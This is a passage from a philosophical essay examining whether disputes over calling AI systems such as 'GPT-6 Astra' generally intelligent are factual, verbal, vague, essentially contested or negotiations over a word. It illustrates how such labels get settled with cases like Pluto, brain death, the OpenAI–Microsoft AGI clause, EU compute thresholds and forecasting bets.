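A more direct reply is to fix who the judges are. Theorists of colour can do this by defining "red" by how things look to people as they are now. If a disease made tomatoes look grey to everyone next year, tomatoes would still be red. This works well for colour because human eyesight has changed so little that the choice of date hardly matters, but reactions to machines can change within a few years. An average interrogator in 1950, who had never chatted with a computer, could easily judge the same chatbot differently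 from an average interrogator today, who may chat with one every morning. It is hard to justify choosing either year's judges without already assuming that they are right.

We could instead appeal to ideal judges, who know all the facts and have no prejudices. But Turing thought that knowing how something works destroys the impression of intelligence, so a judge who understood brains completely might see only donkey-work in them too, and conclude that nobody is intelligent. We could tell ideal judges to ignore that feeling, much as Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, in the commentary that Daily Nous reported, ask us to set aside our bias in favour of human beings. But to decide which feelings are biases, we need some other standard, such as what the system can do, and that standard, more than the judges, then determines what counts as intelligent. If we define ideal judges as those who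 always recognise intelligence correctly, the account becomes true but uninformative. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls such definitions "whatever-it-takes" formulations.

A third reply appeals to a different reaction. Wheeler mentions Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as if it had them. Familiarity weakens this reaction less. A programmer who knows every line of a chess program may no longer find it impressive, but she can still predict its next move by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. This is a more stable basis for an account of intelligence, though it depends much less on how anyone feels, because whether a prediction succeeds depends on what the machine does.

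### One machine and two communities

Suppose the same machine plays the imitation game in two towns. It fools people in Hillside, who have never encountered it, 35 percent of the time, but it fools people in Portside, who grew up with it, only 5 percent of the time. In both towns, a man pretending to be a woman succeeds 30 percent of the time, so the machine passes in Hillside and fails in Portside.

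We could say that it is intelligent for Hillside and not for Portside, just as chocolate is poisonous for dogs and not for people. But then the two towns wouldn't be disagreeing, and they would surely think that they were. Alternatively, we could pool all the interrogators. If a share *h* of them comes from Hillside, the machine fools

35*h* + 5(1 − *h*)

percent of them overall. This reaches 30 percent only when *h* is at least five-sixths. The machine could then lose its pass because families in Portside had more children, which seems a poor reason to change our minds about a machine.

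A more sensible question would be how people in Portside recognise the machine. If they have noticed that it never uses semicolons, people in Hillside have learned nothing about its intelligence. But if they have noticed that it loses track of any story with more than five characters, people in Hillside have learned about a real weakness and may well revise their opinion. What matters is whether people are reacting to something the machine can or can't do.

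### A mind that nobody observes

A creature living under the ice of a distant moon might invent traps, teach its young and work out how to escape when the ice shifts, then die out before anyone finds it. If intelligence required someone to actually react to it, this creature would not have been intelligent, which is hard to believe.

A response-dependence theorist can say that a creature nobody ever observed was intelligent because suitable judges *would* have reacted to it in the right way, just as a tomato in a closed fridge is red because of how it would look to suitable viewers. But if the creature froze with fear whenever another animal came near, or took a century to finish a thought, no judge would ever get the right impression of it. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about a chameleon that is green in the dark but turns red as soon as anyone switches on a light.

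If we imagined judges who could watch without being there and live for thousands of years, we would be choosing those conditions because we already believed that the creature was intelligent and wanted judges who could see that it was. Wheeler's model handles the case more easily. He mentions an imaginary sample of H₂O in Siberia that doesn't look or feel like water to anyone, and we would still call it water because of its chemistry. On his model, the creature would likewise be intelligent if the right processes were going on inside it. Proudfoot's criterion doesn't settle the case, since it covers only computers and is only a sufficient condition.

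### From "intelligent" to "general"

Even if intelligence depends on how we react, general intelligence might not. Nobody can see at a glance that a system can handle most kinds of problem, the way they can see that a tomato is red. If an interrogator asks ten questions chosen at random from everything that matters, and the machine has a weakness that affects 5 percent of such questions, she has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing it. She also can't test by text whether the machine can do physical tasks such as folding a shirt.

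Experience of judging people is a poor guide to judging AI, because its abilities are uneven in a way that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange. An interrogator who happens to ask about a system's strengths may wrongly assume that it is as good at everything else.

A response-dependent account of "general" would therefore have to specify a different reaction, perhaps the judgement that a system could handle most of what we might reasonably give it. The judges would need to work with the system for a long time on a wide range of tasks, and somebody would have to choose those tasks. They would also need to notice when it failed. An average interrogator can't tell whether a proof in number theory is correct, so the panel would need varied expertise and would have to include some of the people Turing wanted to exclude.

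Such a panel would in effect have a record of what the system can and can't do. If they compared its number of successes with a fixed pass mark, their reactions would add nothing, but their reactions could matter if nobody had fixed the mark. We call a room spacious when it strikes people as having plenty of space, and we can't learn from measurement exactly how many square metres that takes. "General" may work similarly. Greg Brockman seemed to have something like this in mind when he tried to predict which model would cross most people's threshold. Nearly any panel would agree that Deep Blue isn't general and that a system that did everything people can do would be, so their reactions would decide only the cases in between.

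## Whether the disagreement is about facts, words or values

Two people who disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent may expect it to do different things, in which case at least one of them is wrong about the facts. But they may also agree about everything it can do and still disagree, which writers on AGI explain in different ways. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion to people who use different definitions without saying so, which suggests that shared definitions would help. They wouldn't settle the "value-laden conflict" that *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes between people who want a high-performance tool and people who want to understand and recreate the human mind.

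Philosophers have four main diagnoses for a dispute that outlasts agreement on the facts, and we can test for each:

- In a *verbal dispute*, the parties use a word differently. If we ban the word, they find nothing left to disagree about.
- In a dispute over a *borderline case*, they use the word in much the same way, but it is vague and the case falls in its grey area. If we ask about other cases, they agree about the clear ones on both sides.
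- An *essentially contested concept* stands for a complex achievement whose parts people rank differently, with no general principle to decide between them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie listed seven conditions for such concepts, which we can check one by one.
- In a *metalinguistic negotiation*, the parties are arguing about how people ought to use the word. If we offer each side a word of its own, at least one still insists on having the old one.

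One argument can involve several of these.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. He borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see the difference, they have nothing more to argue about.

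Most words are harder to define than "go round", so Chalmers recommends a method that doesn't require definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute isn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it probably is.

Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if both parties would agree on the original question once they agreed on whether the sentence is true.

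Suppose Ana says that Astra is AGI and Ben says it isn't. Both know its scores on ARC Prize's games and that it completes about one freelance project in five. Suppose they then stop using "AGI" and close synonyms such as "generally intelligent". Ana says that Astra can attempt almost any task a person can do at a computer. Ben says that it doesn't do most paid work better than people. Each accepts what the other has said, so this part of their disagreement ends.

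Chalmers calls his shortcut for such cases the subscript gambit. We replace the banned word with two new ones, say AGI₁ for Ana's meaning and AGI₂ for Ben's. Ana and Ben agree that Astra is AGI₁ but not AGI₂.

They may still disagree about how Astra would cope with unfamiliar tasks. They could test this on a hundred office jobs unlike anything it has practised, each of which a competent adult could do after a ten-minute explanation. Ben expects Astra to botch at least thirty, and Ana expects it to botch fewer than five. If the result would change the loser's mind about the label, the original dispute was partly factual, and they can settle that part by running the test.

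Gary Marcus raised a question of this kind in September. ARC Prize had found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models in its own shorthand, recording, for instance, which control rotated the mechanism and which extended it. Marcus was impressed, but said the key unknown was how robust this ability is, which is a question that can be asked without the term "AGI".

Other disagreements that survive the ban are irrelevant. Ana and Ben may disagree about whether AI will put most accountants out of work by 2030, but that is a separate argument if the answer wouldn't change either one's verdict on Astra.

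### A dispute over understanding

Ben may also say that Astra doesn't understand the circuit boards it lays out. This could be another disagreement about words, like the one over "AGI", so we apply the method again. Ana uses "understand" to mean having a model of the board that lets Astra predict what will happen if it moves a component, while Ben uses it to mean consciously grasping what the board is for.

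Ana and Ben could test for the first kind of understanding by asking Astra to predict the effects of changes it hasn't seen before, but there is no accepted test for the second. If Ana thinks Astra is conscious and Ben thinks it isn't, they disagree about Astra itself, even though neither can prove the other wrong. If they agree that it isn't conscious and disagree only about whether general intelligence requires consciousness, they are back to arguing about the banned word.

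Ben might be unable to say what he means by "conscious" in other words, but Chalmers warns that this wouldn't make the dispute verbal. If a language's only moral word were "good", its speakers could still disagree about morality, even though they couldn't state their disagreement without that word. He thinks this happens only with especially basic concepts. Consciousness is a plausible example, but "AGI" clearly isn't, since people have defined it in simpler terms in so many ways.

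Chalmers also stresses that the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. So whether the dispute over "Is Astra AGI?" is verbal depends on who is arguing. People can also use the same words to make different claims. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both said that AGI had arrived, but they didn't agree on the facts if Huang meant high performance at particular jobs and Brockman meant something broader.

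### Borderline cases and the sorites paradox

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where someone could know every relevant fact and still not know whether the word applies. Brockman seems to think "AGI" is vague. At the launch he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a news report that Siegler quotes.

Vague words give rise to the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, yet if we keep going we end up with no sand at all. We can construct the same paradox for general intelligence with a list of 10,000 varied tasks:

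1. A system that can do all 10,000 is general.
2. If a system that can do some number of them is general, so is a system that can do one fewer.
3. So a system that can do none of them is general.

The conclusion is absurd, but the second premise is hard to give up, because it seems silly to say that a system stops being general when it forgets how to descale a kettle. Some philosophers reply that there is a sharp line, perhaps at 8,214 tasks, but that we can't find out where it is. Others say that generality comes in degrees. On this view, each forgotten task makes a system one ten-thousandth less general, which nobody would notice, but a system that has forgotten all 10,000 is not general at all.

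A third reply is that our use of the word "general" allows the line to be drawn in many places, for example anywhere from 6,000 to 9,500 tasks. Wherever we draw it, a system crosses it by becoming able to do one more task. But no single step crosses every possible line, which is why none of them seems to matter. This reply also explains how a vague word can have clear cases. A system that can do 9,800 of the tasks is general wherever we draw the line, and one that can do twelve isn't. Only systems within that range are borderline. The argument that "general" is meaningless because nobody can say exactly where it begins would also make "bald" and "heap" meaningless.

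### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about where the Bay Area ends, but someone driving there from Chicago can ignore the disagreement until she gets close, because every proposed border lies in much the same direction. Similarly, AI researchers could talk about AGI for years without saying exactly what it was, because no existing system was close to it.

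A post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes a similar comparison, to a holiday in New York. From far away the destination is obvious, but travellers who are nearly there have to ask whether they meant the state or the city, and which Broadway theatre they want. The post concludes that we must be very close to AGI, since people disagree so widely about whether we have reached it. Huxiu's article instead concludes from the same dispute that AGI can't have arrived.

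People can agree about what an AI does and still dispute whether it is general, if they mean different things by the word. A traveller in Albany has reached New York if that means the state, but is still about 150 miles away if it means the city. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that critics largely agreed with them about what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. GPT-4 later scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so this dispute was about a system far below at least one of the thresholds.

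The driving comparison also makes progress look more even than it is. A driver approaching the Bay Area gets closer to all its proposed borders at about the same time, but Astra does very well at ARC Prize's games and badly at freelance projects. It therefore meets, or nearly meets, one definition of generality while remaining far from another.

Vagueness therefore explains less of the dispute than Brockman's remark suggests. Morris and colleagues' requirement that a system pass a very high share of tasks is vague, and two people who accept it could reasonably differ over a system that passed 88 percent. But Astra falls well short of outperforming people at most paid work, so it isn't a borderline case on that standard. And a machine that did every job better than people but had to read the whole internet first would clearly meet the standard in OpenAI's charter and clearly fail Joscha Bach's.

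### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. The team that plays best is the champion. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. At any moment one team has the most supporters, and everyone may admit that it is "effectively" the champion. But the other teams' supporters go on calling their own side "the true champions", because they think it plays the game as it should be played.

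This is another use for the word "truly". A sceptic could admit that most people now call Astra AGI and still say that it isn't truly general. She would mean that the majority admires the wrong features, as a supporter of the straight bowlers might say about the fans of speed.

Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life were contested in this way. The table shows whether general intelligence meets each of his seven conditions.

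| Condition | How general intelligence compares | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a valued achievement | Companies set out to build it and announce it with pride | Yes |
| The achievement has several parts | Learning, memory, reasoning, practical skill and more | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders | ARC Prize puts efficient learning first, OpenAI's charter paid work | Yes |
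| It can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Chess mattered far less after Deep Blue | Yes |
| Each party knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Brockman and ARC Prize do; Huang showed no sign of it | Mostly |
| All parties accept the authority of an original example | Most take human beings as the example, but not all | Partly |
| Competition between the parties plausibly develops the achievement as well as possible | Rival tests have exposed one another's gaps | Plausible |

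Gallie added the last two conditions to answer an objection. A critic might say that the teams don't disagree, because one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they are confusingly using one title for two achievements. Gallie replied that the teams are competing for the same title if they all learned the game by imitating the same earlier team, or tradition of teams, and accept it as the model of how to play. He called that model the *exemplar*, and without a shared one the dispute may be only a confusion.

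*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies Gallie's account to AGI but leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar. The obvious candidate is the human mind. ARC Prize values how fast people learn, OpenAI's charter measures machines against the work people do, and John Searle cared about how people understand what they say. Each could accept that people have the features the others emphasise. They also compare machines with different groups of people, such as skilled workers or well-educated adults, but that seems to be a disagreement about which features of the exemplar to copy.

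Some parties reject this exemplar. Yann LeCun denies that people are general, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter designed their measure so that it doesn't depend on them. An engineer who only wants a useful tool may not care whether it resembles a person. That engineer and someone who hopes to recreate the human mind may be arguing about different things when they argue about AGI, as Gallie's critic suspected.

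Gallie didn't apply this condition strictly, and he said that none of his own examples met all seven conditions perfectly. He admitted that art has several independent traditions instead of one, and he accepted a vague history of revolts and reforms against inequality as democracy's exemplar. By that standard, general intelligence meets the condition for most of the people who argue about it.

Arguing about an essentially contested concept can still be worthwhile. Gallie described a wavering supporter who watches a rival team play superbly and sees more clearly what she had admired in the original team. This gives her a good reason to switch sides, though the same match only impresses the other fans. Similarly, someone who thought efficient learning mattered most to general intelligence might see Astra nearly complete ARC Prize's games, learn how many freelance projects it fails, and decide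 that practical competence matters more than she had supposed. Someone more committed to efficient learning might conclude from the same results that the games need improving.

### Arguing over who gets the word

Two cooks can agree on how a stew tastes and how much chilli is in it, but disagree about whether it is spicy. They may be deciding how hot food has to be before they warn their guests. The philosophers Tim Sundell and David Plunkett call this a metalinguistic negotiation. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they write that speakers in such disputes "do not assert conflicting contents". The speakers are negotiating how to use their words, which can include making a vague word precise.

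*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) discusses an old puzzle from R. M. Hare. A missionary meets cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise, but apply it to very different people and actions. If the two sides meant different things by the word, it would be hard to see why they seem to disagree. Plunkett and Sundell answer that people can disagree about what to praise without meaning the same thing by "good".

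People argue over a word when something depends on it. Chalmers points out that what counts as torture may in one sense be a verbal question, but that a community's answer can greatly change its attitude to an act. What counts as AGI also has consequences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can say "we have arrived", which affects company valuations, regulation and research funding. OpenAI's charter says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so announcing AGI would also be a claim about progress on that mission. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan". If she is right, companies have an obvious reason to want to use the term.

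We can test whether the two sides are negotiating over a word by offering them separate words. Suppose everyone agreed to call Astra a "broad system" and to keep "AGI" for machines that do most paid work better than people. If Brockman and his critics were happy with this, they had only misunderstood each other. If OpenAI refused to give up "AGI", or the critics refused to let the company have it, they were negotiating. Sam Altman has dismissed the term, but Brockman still used it at the Astra launch, so the company probably wouldn't give it up easily. On the other side, LeCun and his co-authors were willing to give up the term and proposed replacing AGI with another goal.

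Some philosophers think this diagnosis is overused. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023) objects that it implies speakers don't know what they are saying, since people who argue about whether a stew is spicy think they are talking about the stew. The objection is reasonable in the case of Toby Walsh, who was predicting what Astra would fail to do and wasn't lobbying for a definition. It is weaker in the case of Rebecca Johnson, who asked outright why economic value should set the threshold.

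Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. It isn't necessary because two people can disagree about whether companies should build machines that replace nurses without using any disputed word. It isn't sufficient because two engineers can negotiate over whether to label a spreadsheet column "general" or "broad" when both only want a tidy spreadsheet. So even if we show that people are negotiating over "AGI", we still have to find out what each side wants to use the word for.

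### Values built into definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what is worthwhile. Like Klotz, they treat intelligence as a thick concept, and they think people can't agree on a definition because their values conflict.

Some definitions make these values fairly obvious. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss OpenAI's charter and a test from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Neither test gives credit for raising one's own children well.

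Other choices look more technical but may also involve values. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their definition of AGI, although these seem no harder to measure than mental ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that this ranks the mind above the body, which is a value judgement, and that it can influence which machines people build. They also discuss whether an AGI has to work the way a human mind does. They say in a footnote that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, and that we shouldn't settle such questions by definition. This is a good reason not to define AGI as something that works like a brain before anyone knows whether a machine could get the same results another way.

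They show that definitions have consequences for things people value, but not that values explain every choice. A research team might leave out physical tasks because it can't afford a robot, for example. We can test whether a dispute is about values by imagining different facts and seeing whether anyone's position changes. Johnson told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Suppose governments doubled nurses' pay. If we measured economic value by wages, nursing would then count for more under the charter's definition, although nurses and machines could do no more than before. Johnson would presumably still object, because she thinks pay is the wrong measure of care. Her disagreement with the charter is therefore about values, and she has reason to say that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading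 as a benchmark problem".

### An excuse for bad definitions?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the variety of ideas about AGI "is not a bug". A critic could object that if people are bound to disagree about what AGI is, Huang need not say what he means by it, and a company can choose whichever definition its latest model meets.

A contested concept can still have definitions that are bad by everyone's standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Someone who cares most about work and someone who cares most about learning can both see that this is a fault. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, gives examples from medical education, where people keep arguing about "competence" and "professionalism". Medical schools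 still have to decide which students pass, so they should write down their criteria even though competence is contested.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also tries to show how much a claim of AGI depends on the definition used. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a performance-based definition supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or learning efficiency didn't, and the economic one needed evidence about whether machines were replacing workers. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another assessor might reach different results. Still, anyone who announces AGI could publish the same exercise.

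The critic is right that people can use the label "essentially contested" to end an argument, although Gallie meant it as a reason to argue better. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would treat rival uses of it as a permanent source of useful criticism. He admitted that they might instead give up on persuasion and try to crush their opponents.

### Sorting the arguments about AGI

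Walsh predicted that Astra would fail at something trivial, which is a claim about facts. Brockman could accept that the prediction came true and still call Astra AGI, because he never said that an AGI makes no childish mistakes.

LeCun's disagreement with Demis Hassabis is mostly about words. Without the word "general", both can agree that human brains specialise to some degree and that people have still learned chess and built aircraft. They would still disagree about whether researchers should pursue a different goal, as LeCun thinks they should. The answer depends on what people want from AI and on which approach will work.

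Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Bach also start out using the word differently, since one cares about how many things a machine can do and the other about how little it needs in order to learn them. But both abilities are part of what people admire in human intelligence, and neither man is likely to be satisfied with giving each meaning its own subscript. Gallie's account fits them better than Chalmers's does. Johnson's argument with OpenAI is a dispute about values and a negotiation over a powerful word. Vagueness will matter more when machines can do nearly everything on some agreed list and people have to decide whether that is enough.

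Without using the words "AGI" or "intelligent", Tim Maudlin could still disagree with Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors about whether a machine that answers as well as a person probably produces its answers in a similar way. That is a factual question about machines and brains, even if nobody yet knows enough about either to answer it.

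## How a disputed label can be settled

People stop arguing about a label for several reasons. Somebody makes a discovery, an authority gives a ruling, or people who need the word for a particular purpose define it for that purpose. Sometimes a case meets everybody's standard, or people drop the word and describe what they see. Each of these could end part of the argument about AGI for some of the people in it.

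### Discovery

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a whale was a fish. State law required inspectors to check fish oil, and a merchant named Samuel Judd had refused to pay the inspector's fee on barrels of whale oil. Naturalists had classed whales as mammals for sixty years, and one of the best known in the country testified that they were. The jury still found for the inspector. Nobody seriously disputed that whales breathe air and suckle their young, but the jurors could accept those facts and still call a whale a fish.

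A discovery settles a label only for people who accept it as decisive. If general intelligence is a natural kind, as water is, researchers might one day find the process behind it. Tim Maudlin might change his mind about language models if somebody showed that they work out their answers much as people do. But that finding wouldn't change the verdict of someone who applies OpenAI's charter, which has a requirement about paid work but none about how the machine does it. It therefore helps to ask people before the experiment which result would change their verdict.

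### Planets and brain death

The International Astronomical Union settled the definition of "planet" by a vote of its members on 24 August 2006. The year before, a team in California had announced the discovery of Eris, which orbits beyond Neptune and seemed to be larger than Pluto. Either Eris was the tenth planet or Pluto's status was in doubt. A committee first proposed counting as a planet anything that orbits the Sun and is heavy enough for its own gravity to make it round. That would have made twelve planets, including Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon, with more likely to follow. The members instead added a third requirement, that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a dwarf planet.

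When the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, nobody had learned anything new about Pluto that week. Fewer than one in twenty of the union's members voted, and some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they care more about what a world is like than about what shares its orbit. The vote changed textbooks but little else. NASA's New Horizons probe, launched seven months before the vote, flew past Pluto in 2015 as planned.

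The legal definition of death changed for more urgent reasons. By the 1960s a ventilator could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Surgeons had also begun to transplant hearts, which they could take only from the dead. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed to count such patients as dead, openly citing practical reasons such as the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy over obtaining organs. Under a model law of 1981, which most American states adopted in some form, a person is dead if either the heart and lungs or the entire brain has irreversibly stopped functioning.

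The dispute over death mattered more than the one over Pluto because so much depended on the answer and people had to act on it immediately. Astronomers can disagree about the word "planet" for their whole careers, but doctors had to know whether they could switch off a ventilator or remove a heart, and courts had to know who had killed whom. In a 1974 California case, a man who had shot someone in the head argued that the surgeon who removed the victim's heart was the real killer.

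The law still left much unsettled. In December 2013 doctors in Oakland declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead after surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which lets people reject brain death on religious grounds, and she stayed on a ventilator there until 2018. California and New Jersey issued death certificates more than four years apart. Each state's law settled what her doctors could do, but her mother still didn't accept that Jahi had died in 2013. Doctors also disagree about whether the usual tests detect the loss of *all* brain function, since some patients who meet the criteria still regulate certain hormones. A commission trying to revise the model law suspended its work in 2023 because its members couldn't agree.

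Nobody has the authority to define "AGI" that astronomers have over their own terms, but in February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI in California and asked the court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI. He withdrew that suit and later brought another, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Drew, in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, wrote that AGI was central to the case but that nobody discussed it directly. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the case ended without a ruling on what AGI is.

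### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk had asked about GPT-4 because a great deal of money depended on the answer. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, it planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. The contract became public as an exhibit at the Musk trial, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes a passage from it that repeats the charter's definition almost word for word. A machine that did most paid jobs slightly better than the people who now do them would have been AGI under the contract, but might still have fallen far short of the expertise described in the announcement.

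Microsoft's licence from OpenAI did not cover AGI, and VentureBeat reported in 2023 that OpenAI's six-member board would decide when the company had reached it. Huxiu describes the AGI clause as a safeguard for OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity. Investors could profit until OpenAI reached AGI, after which the technology would be too important to be one company's private property.

The arrangement let one party end the other's rights by applying a word that nobody could define precisely. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Reuters called a contractual dispute "almost inevitable" because of the vague terms and the sums at stake.

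OpenAI and Microsoft tried to solve the problem with a profit threshold. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes that account, which comes from the news site The Information. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as a condition added to the original definition.

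Profit is far easier to measure than generality, but it is a poor guide to how general a system is. A narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, and a system that could do every job might never earn that much if rivals sold something similar at cost. The condition also concerned what OpenAI's systems were *able* to earn, so the two companies could still have argued about a forecast.

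In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The same deal made the panel's verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. But Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever was earlier, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

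Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". The statement included neither.

Two months later the companies removed AGI from the terms they announced. Microsoft (2026) said on 27 April that its licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean the AGI clause was dead. The expert panel had been part of the deal for six months, and OpenAI had never formally declared AGI for it to verify.

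The two companies agreed on who gets what and until when, without deciding what AGI is. They could do this because the start of 2032 isn't open to dispute, and because each was willing to give up whatever it might have gained from the clause. Their agreement doesn't bind anyone else, but it allowed Greg Brockman to welcome journalists to the AGI era in September without starting a dispute over Microsoft's licence.

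### The European Union's test for generality

Lawmakers can't replace a difficult word with a date when they need the word to define which systems a law covers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of "general-purpose" AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition leaves open how many tasks a model must perform and how distinct they must be.

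In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that rely largely on how much computation went into training. As a rule, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of the computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with a billion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens would come to about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²³.

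The threshold is only an indication. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained just to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even though its training used ten times that much computation, because it can do too few things. Once a general-purpose model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations, the law also presumes that the model has capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its developer then has heavier duties, but can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model.

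This test settles which companies must document their models and summarise their training data, and a company can estimate the answer before training begins. The test doesn't identify which models are AGI. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, which is above the first threshold, and hardly anyone thinks GPT-3 was AGI. Computation also measures what developers put into a model, so models that fall below the same threshold will become more capable as training methods improve.

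### Bets and forecasting questions

Two people who disagree can write down in advance what would prove one of them wrong. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Miles Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if it can't. If we consider only the money, Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is above

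20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91

or 91 percent.

Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks: following a new film well enough to know when to laugh, doing much the same with a novel, writing short biographies without making anything up, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description each need an expert. The last four, which would challenge even the most talented people, are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

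A winning score has to include at least two of the last four tasks, so almost no human would pass. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. That wording is sensible, because a system that managed only six could still be as general as most people. The two men left out physical tasks and won't accept ten completely separate systems.

Judges whom both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the result. They have broad discretion, which they will need because nobody can measure whether a screenplay is of Oscar calibre. Even the proof task, which looked precise, needed clarifying. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, Marcus and Brundage said that the AI would have to succeed on all twenty papers, and that every paper would build on mathematics that computers can already check.

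Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games and its formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof suggest progress on two of them. Neither result meets the exact terms, which require success at almost any video game and formal versions of proofs from twenty papers. AGI Society notes that Marcus cited the tasks when he responded to Jensen Huang's announcement in September, so he still treats them as a relevant standard.

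Forecasting sites need similar rules, and the rules can fail in several ways. On Metaculus, where people forecast events for points, one question asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. The AI has to pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in the mathematics section of a college entrance exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted all but the game as reportedly met (Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026)). But three different models had met those three criteria, and the question requires a single system to meet all four.

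Whether AI has passed the Turing test is also less clear than Mollick's count suggests. The question refers to the standard for a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers this standard the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), ended in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous".

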